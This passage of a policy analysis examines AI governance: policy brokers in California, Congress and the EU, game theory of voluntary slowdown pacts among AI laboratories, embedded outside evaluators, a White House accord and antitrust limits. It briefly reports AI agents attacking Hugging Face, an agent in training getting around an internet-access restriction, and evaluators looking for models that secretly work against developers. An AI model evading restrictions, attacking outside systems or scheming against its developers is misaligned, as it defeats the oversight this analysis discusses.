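Shared policy core beliefs hold a coalition together, and its members will give up secondary points before they admit weakness in a core belief. Agreements therefore tend to begin with details. Sabatier and Christopher Weible, in a chapter of Sabatier's *Theories of the Policy Process* (2007), use the example of Lake Tahoe, where people who want to develop the land and people who want to preserve it might agree to restrict building on steep, eroding slopes. The AI camps have found disclosure similarly easy to agree on,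 because a company can publish its safety plan without conceding that a government should judge it.

The framework also predicts a "devil shift", in which people think their opponents are more powerful and more malicious than they are. Sabatier and Weible attribute this to people remembering defeats better than victories and interpreting new information through what they already believe. Only half of the prediction fits the American dispute over AI. Leicht found plenty of suspicion between the camps in 2025, but he also found both too confident of winning. People who overrate their opponents' power should be too pessimistic. A broker between these camps may therefore have to lower their expectations as well as calm their fears.

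The framework also predicts that allies and opponents in a major dispute stay much the same for about a decade. The AI dispute is too young for a proper test, but OpenAI went from supporting a ban on state AI laws to requesting a stricter state law in little more than a year. The framework does better in predicting that leaders of groups that exist for a cause have less freedom to change position than leaders of groups that exist for economic gain. If so, a broker should find it easier to shift a company than an advocacy group.

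Sabatier and Weible combined the framework with research on mediation to list nine conditions that help long-standing opponents reach an agreement:

- Both sides find the current situation unacceptable, which researchers call a hurting stalemate.
- The talks include every important group, even the difficult ones, since a group left out can wreck the result.
- A respected neutral person chairs the talks.
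- The participants decide by consensus.
- Members of different coalitions pay for the process.
- The same people keep attending, for at least half a dozen meetings over a year or so.
- Much of the disagreement concerns facts, which research can help to settle.
- The participants come to trust one another to listen and to keep promises.
- Nobody has a more attractive place to take the dispute, such as a court or another legislature.

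Weible and Nohrstedt consider the hurting stalemate the most important of these, and a stalemate counts as hurting for them only if neither side can get what it wants elsewhere. By that standard, the dispute over a federal AI law was not yet a hurting stalemate at the end of 2026. The safety-first camp could still win in the states, and the capability-first camp could still hope for help from the courts and the president.

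### What brokers do, and why they bother

A broker may carry information between the sides, look for trades, draft text, or give each side a respectable reason to accept terms it would have been embarrassed to propose, but few brokers do all four.

The first job can be enough to save a deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that safety groups would accept a law with a maximum fine of at least $2 million, and companies would accept one of up to $4 million. In public the groups demand $10 million and the companies refuse any fine, so each side may conclude that no deal is possible. Neither wants to reveal its real limit, because the other would then offer exactly that. A broker who hears both limits in private can suggest $3 million without disclosing either one. The method fails if the sides also bluff to the broker. If the safety groups claim they need at least $5 million, the broker will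 see no overlap, and both sides will lose a deal they would have accepted.

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith thought brokers mainly want to keep conflict within acceptable limits and reach a reasonable solution. Ingold and Varone, in *Treating Policy Brokers Seriously*, doubt that this explains why anyone would spend time and staff on other people's disputes. Their network analysis of the participants in Swiss climate policy from 1990 to 2008 found two brokers, a government agency and a political party, which both acted strategically in their own interests. An agency may gain budget and powers from brokering, for example, and a party divided on the subject may avoid a split.

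Ingold and Varone also found that brokers had more influence because opponents could block a law in a parliamentary committee or force a referendum on it. Each coalition fears the other will use such a veto, so it becomes more willing to compromise. The study is peer-reviewed, but it covers one policy in a country with strong habits of consensus. Congress has at least as many places to block a bill, and brokers have done badly there. Veto threats probably help a broker only when both sides would dislike the outcome of a veto, and deadlock in Congress suits one camp better than the other.

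Interest groups can also gain from brokering. *The Logic of Brokerage* (2026), a *Political Studies* article, argues that groups that work with their opponents can become long-term political insiders. Its example is climate politics, where alliances between major emitters and environmental groups go back to the 1990s. A group that gains from brokering has a reason to prefer a poor agreement to none, and to stay on good terms with the parties to the next negotiation, who usually include large companies.

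A broker who arrives when a deal is already close will look effective, so judging each of the following cases requires asking what would probably have happened without the broker.

### Newsom's expert group

When Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked three experts to help California write workable rules: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (Governor of California, 2024). Li had once been chief AI scientist at Google Cloud (CalMatters, 2025). Cuéllar later became better known in this debate as president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

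Researchers, mostly from those three institutions, wrote the text. They published a draft in March 2025, took public comments until 8 April and finished in June. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) thank reviewers who disagreed about a great deal. The reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had signed the letter calling SB 1047 "the bare minimum", and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist well known for doubting predictions of AI catastrophe. The report lists no reviewer as an employee of a frontier developer.

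As a broker, the group was therefore closer to what the framework calls a professional forum, where experts from opposing coalitions argue under the norms of their profession, than to a mediator. Neither camp sent delegates to bargain, and the final report took no position on any bill. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected such a forum to help opponents learn from each other if it was prestigious enough to make them take part. They also thought that technical information could change policy without converting either side, by changing the minds of the people in between. The governor was the most important of those people in California.

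Newsom had written in his veto message that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", which can sound like a demand to wait until AI has hurt someone. Bommasani and colleagues addressed this position directly in one of the report's eight principles, which said that sound evidence includes modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies, as well as observed harms. Newsom could then sign a law about catastrophes that had not happened and still say he had followed the evidence.

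The main recommendations fared unevenly in SB 53:

| What the experts recommended | What SB 53 did |
|---|---|
| More openness about safety practices and tests before release | Required it of large developers |
| More openness about training data and the effects of models in use | Mostly left it out |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Covered employees who work on safety risks |
| Outside evaluation, with legal protection for the evaluators | Asked large developers only to describe their use of outsiders |
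| A system for reporting harmful events | Created one with a narrow definition of an incident |
| Thresholds that can change with the technology | Ordered yearly advice to the legislature |

The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said that SB 53 "enacts recommendations" of the expert group and traced the bill's rules on disclosure, incidents and whistleblowers to the group's report. When Newsom signed the bill, Wiener also thanked him for convening the experts, according to the Governor of California (2025). Some of this was tactical, because Wiener's office published its account while Newsom was still deciding, when it helped to tell him that the bill carried out his own experts' advice. But KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* also concluded that the group had helped lay the groundwork for SB 53.

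Without the California expert group, Wiener would probably still have introduced a bill in 2025, since Newsom had promised to keep working with the legislature. Wiener could also have chosen disclosure on his own, because leading companies already published safety plans. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act a few days before the California experts finished, so a legislature could act without their final report. Newsom's signature is harder to explain without the experts. He had just rejected one bill after a fight that divided his own party, and they gave him a way to sign the next one without seeming to reverse himself. The group may have brought California's law forward by a year or more, and it probably strengthened the preference for disclosure over liability.

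Critics dislike that preference. Tech Policy Press' *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* compares the decision to convene a group with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which have used calls for more research to put off regulation. The charge of delay is unconvincing, because Newsom signed a law exactly a year after he announced the group. The complaint about liability is stronger. If a respected report says little about making companies pay for harm, legislators can leave the subject out without having to argue against it. Companies may gain from that even if none of them influenced the report.

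Companies gained from the timing, because an expert group can shape the first version of a bill, but lobbyists are still at work when legislators settle the last. The experts published their final report eleven weeks before the amendments of 5 September, in which Wiener dropped independent audits to satisfy opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still described the bill as an attempt to implement the report.

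### Two brokers who were also parties

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had more power than Newsom's experts, because members of Congress can introduce a bill and vote for it. They found a trade between the camps and drafted it. Each could also point to a co-author from the other party, which made it easier for Obernolte, a Republican, to support new duties on developers and for Trahan, a Democrat, to support preemption. On the day they published the proposal, Kelley (2026) described it as bipartisan in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

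Publishing a draft before introducing a bill also let the sponsors gather information, and they narrowed the preemption clause after hearing the objections. But public objections show what a group opposes more clearly than what it would accept.

Neither sponsor could be neutral, because Obernolte and Trahan each had a party to satisfy and views of their own. Ingold and Varone, by contrast, expect brokers to come from the middle or to lack strong beliefs on the subject. Trahan's move to a federal floor after the midterms was reasonable for a Democratic negotiator, but a mediator could not have made it without losing the other side's confidence.

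Their double role also had advantages. An outside mediator could have kept both sides' trust but could not have brought any votes. Three Republicans sponsored the July bill, and it is hard to see how a university or think tank could have persuaded them to. But the pair had no authority to make commitments for anyone else, including the Speaker and the president on Obernolte's side and the safety groups on Trahan's.

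If the two had never worked together, Congress would probably be in much the same position, with no federal law on frontier safety. The Senate talks had their own negotiators and history. But next year's negotiators would have no detailed House text with Republican sponsors to amend. That could matter a lot if the president's position changes, because legislators who suddenly want a law tend to start from an existing draft.

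The charge of favouring the well-funded fits the June draft, with its broad freeze on state laws, better than the July bill. The sponsors gave up much of the freeze under pressure from groups with far less money than the developers. The employees who lost their whistleblower protection in the July bill are rich by most standards, but they had no negotiator of their own.

### Spain and the AI Act

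European governments faced a harder deadline. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier uses. General-purpose models fit that scheme poorly because one model can serve thousands of purposes. Legislators added separate rules for them late in the process, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) recounts. By autumn 2023, those rules threatened the whole law.

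The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, both had to agree on the final text. Their negotiators meet with the Commission in talks called trilogues. One trilogue broke down on 10 November, when Germany, France and Italy rejected tighter regulation of foundation models, the large models on which other products depend (Bareis, 2023). In a joint paper that month, the three governments proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties.

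France, Germany and Italy needed only one more country, of any size, to block a law. The Council normally needs 55 percent of governments, representing 65 percent of the EU's population, to pass one, so four governments with more than 35 percent of the population can block it. These three have about 47 percent between them.

Spain held the Council's rotating presidency, so it had to negotiate with Parliament on behalf of all the governments, including the three objectors. Like Obernolte and Trahan, it was both a broker and a party. Spain and Parliament had proposed a tiered approach, with stricter rules only for "high-impact" models. This changed the question from whether to regulate general-purpose models to which of them to regulate, and how heavily. In the framework's terms, Spain moved part of the dispute from core beliefs to secondary ones, where compromise is easier.

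The negotiators agreed in December, after a meeting that lasted 36 hours according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The Act kept two tiers of duties. All developers of general-purpose models must, among other things, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes the distinction between the two tiers as unique among the world's AI laws.

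Parliament got binding duties backed by fines. The three governments got an exemption for most developers from the heaviest duties, lighter treatment of open models, and a code of practice that would settle the details later, with companies taking part. All the member states, including the three that had objected, approved the text in February 2024.

Both sides wanted the rest of the Act and had little time to agree, since Spain's presidency ended on 31 December and Parliament faced elections the following June. Their situation was much closer to a hurting stalemate than anything in Washington. The deadlines also make Spain's contribution harder to measure, because they would have pushed any competent presidency towards a compromise. But without an existing tiered proposal, the easiest way to save the Act might have been to drop most of the duties on general-purpose models. Spain probably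 made some binding rules for the largest models more likely. It also had its own reason to try, since a presidency gets credit for the laws it finishes.

Corporate Europe Observatory judges that the French, German and Italian front largely succeeded, and attributes this to lobbying. The founder of Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, met the entire German cabinet at a retreat in August 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) adds that 86 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with industry. That figure is good evidence of unequal access but does not measure influence. The three governments also had their own reasons to protect national companies, and they did not get the self-regulation they had asked for.

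Academic work on the Act offers a less personal explanation for who gained. *The AI Act Roller Coaster* (Palmiotto, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, traces the choices that raised or lowered the protection of fundamental rights as the text developed. *What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compares responses to the Commission's 2020 consultation with the final law. Lake finds that opinions did not divide neatly between industry and civil society, and that proposals expressed as workable duties for companies and regulators survived more often than broad statements of values. The thesis compares only the start and end of a four-year process, so it can't show why any proposal survived. If the pattern is real, it favours organisations that can afford lawyers to turn their concerns into clauses, even when the broker treats everyone alike.

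### The European code of practice

The Act set requirements for developers of general-purpose models but often didn't specify how to meet them. A code of practice would explain how, and companies that followed it could easily show that they complied. In autumn 2024 the Commission's AI Office appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, to write it. Bengio was among those responsible for the safety section. Nearly a thousand participants could comment, including developers, civil society groups, copyright holders and officials from member states.

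These chairs came closer to Sabatier and Weible's description than any other broker here. They were neutral in that they worked for none of the parties, they held many meetings over most of a year, and they controlled the text. But the participants did not have to reach consensus, so the chairs had to judge how much opposition a clause could face and still stay in the text.

They published drafts in November, December and March, and the final code in July 2025, about two months late. Civil society groups were angriest about a change to the list of risks that every developer of a systemic-risk model has to assess. The first draft's list included large-scale discrimination. The third draft made assessing discrimination optional and kept four risks as compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The final code kept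 those four and added an instruction to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. On this point the safety-first camp did better than the researchers and campaigners who focus on present harms.

The final code also calls for developers of these models to bring in independent evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

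By August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had all signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected to the code's treatment of copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer signed.

There would have been rules even without the chairs, because the Act already imposed the duties and let the Commission write common rules itself if the code failed. This gave companies good reason to take part, so the chairs deserve only some of the credit for the long list of signatures. Their influence is easier to see in the code's text. Few civil servants are experts in testing for dangerous capabilities, so Commission officials working alone might well have written vaguer provisions on it, leaving developers freer to decide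 what counted as adequate.

Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* quotes a familiar charge from two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process". Some advantage was built into the design and gave companies leverage that did not depend on lobbying. The chairs needed information that only developers had, and the code would have failed if no large developer had signed it, whereas it did not need the signature of any civil rights group.

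The pressure had limited effect, since the chairs kept outside evaluation and accepted Meta's refusal to sign the code. The Act still applies to Meta's models, so the company has to show by other means that it complies.

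## Can rival laboratories bind one another?

No law like the EU's AI Act enforces a pact among laboratories. A company that refuses to join has no obligations under it, and one that joins and then cheats faces only the penalties that other members can impose. Even so, laboratories have made many safety promises since 2023, and in September 2026 the heads of several said they wanted to slow down.

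### Why laboratories race when all would rather slow down

Suppose two laboratories agree to slow development. In this invented example, each gets 3 points in any period when both keep the pact and 1 when both break it. If only one breaks it, that laboratory gets 5 from pulling ahead and the other gets 0. In a single period, each laboratory does better by breaking the pact whatever its rival does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore break it and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3.

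Repetition can change this, because a laboratory that breaks the pact may find its rival racing in later periods. Suppose both race in every period after a breach. Let *w* be the weight a laboratory gives to the next period compared with the present one, so that the period after that counts for *w*², and so on. Keeping the pact brings 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total. Breaking it brings 5 now and 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping it is at least as good when *w* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

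That calculation assumes the rival notices a breach after one period. If it takes three, the cheat collects 5 three times before its payoff falls to 1. Keeping the pact is then at least as good as cheating only if *w*³ is at least 0.5, which means *w* must be at least about 0.79. A laboratory with a weight of 0.75 would keep the pact if inspectors needed two periods to find a breach, but break it if they needed three. Faster inspection can therefore save a pact even if the penalty stays the same.

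How much weight a laboratory gives to future retaliation by its rivals depends on its patience and on the chance that the race will still be open by then. A laboratory that expects AI to speed up its own research until its lead becomes permanent has little reason to fear retaliation. Inspectors would have to catch that laboratory breaking an agreement during training, because it may release the model months later or never.

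Real laboratories also disagree about what would count as too dangerous. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) points to experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate, because each expected the others to hold back. Mengesha proposes that a public authority collect plans from laboratories and governments for what each would do in a given emergency. Companies would also have to post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act, so cheating would cost them money even if no rival retaliated.

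### Promises from 2023 to early 2026

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to share safety research and develop common practices. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum doesn't inspect its members' work or limit how fast they develop models.

The same month, seven companies promised the White House that they would test models before release, protect model weights and share information about risks. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues reported scores for the public conduct of 16 companies, including some that had joined later. The average was 53 percent overall and 17 percent for protecting model weights. The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so some low scores may reflect secrecy rather than broken promises.

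At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks naming the risks they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Mengesha finds that the leading laboratories' policies firmly commit them to halt or withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, and name the decision-makers. But each company wrote its policy for itself, and in a crisis a laboratory would not know how its rivals planned to respond.

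In February 2026 Anthropic removed the unconditional pledge to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have in place as its models become more capable. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. In the game, a laboratory that pauses while its rival races gets 0, which explains why a company would not want to make an unconditional promise to pause.

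A conditional promise can support cooperation if rivals know the condition and can check whether it holds. Rivals can't easily do either with Anthropic's promise, because the company judges its own lead. Mengesha had already criticised an Anthropic proposal to allow weaker safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without them. He approved of the rule being conditional and public, but objected that it relaxed a commitment without improving anyone's ability to deal with the harm.

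### From an employees' letter to a White House accord

Four attempts followed in 2026. None created a legal duty to slow down.

| Attempt | Who is bound | What outsiders check | What a breach costs | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier" | No company | Nothing | Possible protests or resignations | Amodei had adopted the phrase for his plan |
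| Amodei's three steps | Anthropic, to the first step only | Safety practices, incidents and training | Reputation | Six evaluators had employee-level access |
| OpenAI's matching promise | OpenAI | Selected models, tests and monitoring systems | Reputation | Four limited pilots |
| White House accord | Six companies | Whether each company's controls work | No legal penalty | First deadlines set for 31 December and 31 January |

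The employees who signed the letter could commit only themselves, since they do not decide their employers' training schedules. They may still have some influence through recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this a "cool dynamic" but worries that candidates may mention a practice just to fit in at Anthropic.

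Amodei had published his plan on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that he changed his mind about speed because AI was playing a growing part in building the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could take over the entire internet. He thought that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

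Amodei's first step is for each company to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". The third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

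Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier development, and promised that OpenAI would take the first step too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. A pact to withhold releases would be much easier to check than one to slow research, because anyone can see a release. It would do little about Amodei's first worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

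### What the evaluators may see

By mid-October Anthropic had given inside access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing what they cover.

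Other evaluators work under tighter limits. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of a chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider wider access once the review was finished.

METR was already investigating Anthropic when the embedded programme began, and its results show both the value and the limits of close access. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, since October 2025, benchmark scores for the company's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also identified three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released. A rival watching only Anthropic's products would have missed much of this.

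Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim is reasonable, but Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that removing the evidence made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Any pact on the speed of AI development would face the same problem. The evidence that would prove to a rival how fast Anthropic is developing AI could also help the rival go faster, so the rival would have to trust an inspector's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

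An inspector can still disagree with the company in public. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's researchers agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI "dramatically" accelerating progress, which it meets when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate and AI is plausibly the reason. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that it already had. She works at METR but had read only the redacted report. The interval around the estimate of 1.9 is too wide to show whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

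Anthropic sped up while Amodei called for a slower pace, but it broke no agreement because no company had adopted his second step. His November essay went further and proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He also described steps that Anthropic had voluntarily taken towards his proposals.

### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI announced on 16 November that four research organisations would assess its work from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will look for models that secretly work against their developers. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training,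 mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These investigations are useful but fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay, and Apollo's will last four months. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to freely. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

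Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expected to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

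Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. He welcomes the pilots but thinks the company may be retreating to the accord, the weaker of the two promises. The pilots could still expand, so in early December it was too soon to call the pledge broken. The pledge also had no deadline, which is a weakness.

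### What the accord adds

President Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, while Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Meta's signature matters because the company had refused the European code and had not joined Anthropic and OpenAI in promising embedded evaluators.

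The signatories agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the one-page text names no common auditor or testing method. Six companies could therefore hire six evaluators who measure different things. The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

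Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its terms set no legal penalty for a signatory that ignores it. A company that misleads investors or customers about its conduct can still be sued. Laboratories may worry more about laws outside the pacts. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control.

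The accord has had some deadlines since officials met the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will "aim" to meet by that January date. These deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company is late.

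### Pauses that companies made alone

Laboratories have sometimes slowed down without an agreement. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning and some work on its Astra model, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts. The training pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access, the company paused most work in which its most capable models could use tools. It reportedly also shelved a public release planned for October.

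Anthropic's pause was narrower. It halted external cybersecurity tests and stopped using some riskier training environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model for safety and security reasons.

OpenAI gave up the most, but it also had the most to repair. Each company chose when to stop and when to start again, and none made its pause conditional on what a rival did. A laboratory whose agents are attacking strangers gains from stopping them even if its rivals carry on, because it avoids lawsuits and lost customers. These pauses are therefore evidence that companies will slow down to fix a known fault, but they provide little evidence about whether a company would give up a lead to reduce a danger the whole industry shares.

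### The competition-law problem

A joint slowdown in AI development by rival laboratories could break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly may be restricting output, whatever their motives. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that existing protections for joint research are only partial.

Companies already face this risk. Nine days after Amodei's essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a private suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers. (SpaceXAI is another name for Musk's xAI.) Two chief executives can publicly favour a slower pace without having agreed on one, but a plaintiff could use their statements to begin building a case.

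Much safety cooperation is probably legal already. Amodei's first step needs no agreement between rivals, since each company can admit evaluators on its own. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement by federal officials that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. But that statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a slowdown pact would require. To monitor the pact, rivals might also want to know one another's training plans, which competition lawyers usually tell companies to keep to themselves. An independent inspector who reported only whether each laboratory had kept the pact would reduce the need to share those plans, but it would still be unclear whether rivals could legally agree on pace or timing.

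Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The two positions are compatible if Lehane meant only talks about safety and Amodei also meant talks about the speed of AI development. But by October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

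Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned firms should not write the rules behind such an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion has some basis, because the leading companies could agree to a pace that suits them and call it safe.

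The Justice Department could review a particular plan and say that it did not intend to sue. That would help, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue, and only Congress could remove that risk. A statute would have to define what the companies may agree on and who supervises them. It should probably also expire unless renewed, and let newcomers take part. The bill would face the same committees, filibuster and president as a safety bill, and Trump opposed Amodei's call to slow down.

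If Congress could overcome those obstacles, it might do better to set the speed limit itself. Companies wouldn't need to agree with one another to obey a law, and the law would also bind a laboratory that refused to join a pact. Amodei's move in November from a waiver towards legislation makes sense for these reasons.

### Preparation for law, or a substitute?

Supporters of voluntary pacts can argue that they let companies and inspectors learn what a law should require. METR and Anthropic had to negotiate redactions and publication, and OpenAI's terms show what happens when a company can choose whom its assessors interview. Legislators drafting a rule on evaluators can now compare the two sets of terms. A company that already pays for evaluators also has a reason to want its rivals to pay. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants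 companies to set standards "in parallel with the regulatory route" because legislation is slow. The accord leaves room for legislation. Its signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

The opposing argument is that a promise can reduce the pressure for a law. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a shift from that approach towards what Trump called "self-policing". Members of Congress who dislike regulation can now say that the companies deserve time to meet their January deadlines. Weak terms may also become the model for a statute. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared this would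 happen with company safety policies.

Calls for legislation have continued since the accord. Trahan published her revised outline seven weeks after the signing, and Amodei, who had signed, wrote in November that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". But a president who already opposed binding rules can now offer the accord in their place. So far, the voluntary pacts have probably helped improve drafts of a future law more than they have helped get one passed.

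## Can governments agree, and how do the three settings compare?

Amodei's third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, may be the hardest, because no higher authority can make governments keep their promises. Each government must also bargain at home, where ministers, legislators and industries can refuse to support what it signs abroad.

### Bargaining at two tables

The political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). At the first level, governments look for terms they can agree on. At the second, each government needs its own side to ratify the terms, either by a formal vote or by informal acceptance. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the range of terms that a government's own side would ratify. Governments can make a lasting deal only where their win-sets overlap.

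Suppose the United States and China are negotiating a deadline for warning each other about serious AI accidents. The United States wants a short deadline but could accept up to 96 hours, while China wants a long one but could accept as little as 48. If they split the difference, they settle on 72. Now suppose the US Senate would reject anything over 60 hours. Only deadlines from 48 to 60 hours remain, and splitting the difference gives 54, so the Senate's limit has helped the American negotiators get a shorter deadline. If that limit were 36 hours, however, there would be no deal.

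The tactic works only if the other government believes the constraint is real. President Trump would struggle to use it in talks over safety rules. The Speaker of the House has largely deferred to him on AI, so China's leader, Xi Jinping, would have little reason to think Congress was holding him back. The tactic would be more credible in talks over chip exports, because members of both parties want tighter limits than Trump has set.

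Divisions at home can also make an agreement possible. At the 1978 Bonn economic summit, the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise and West Germany promised to stimulate its economy. Putnam argued that some officials in each government already wanted the policy that other governments were demanding, and used the foreign pressure to win the argument at home. American officials who want a federal law on reporting AI incidents could use a promise to Beijing in the same way.

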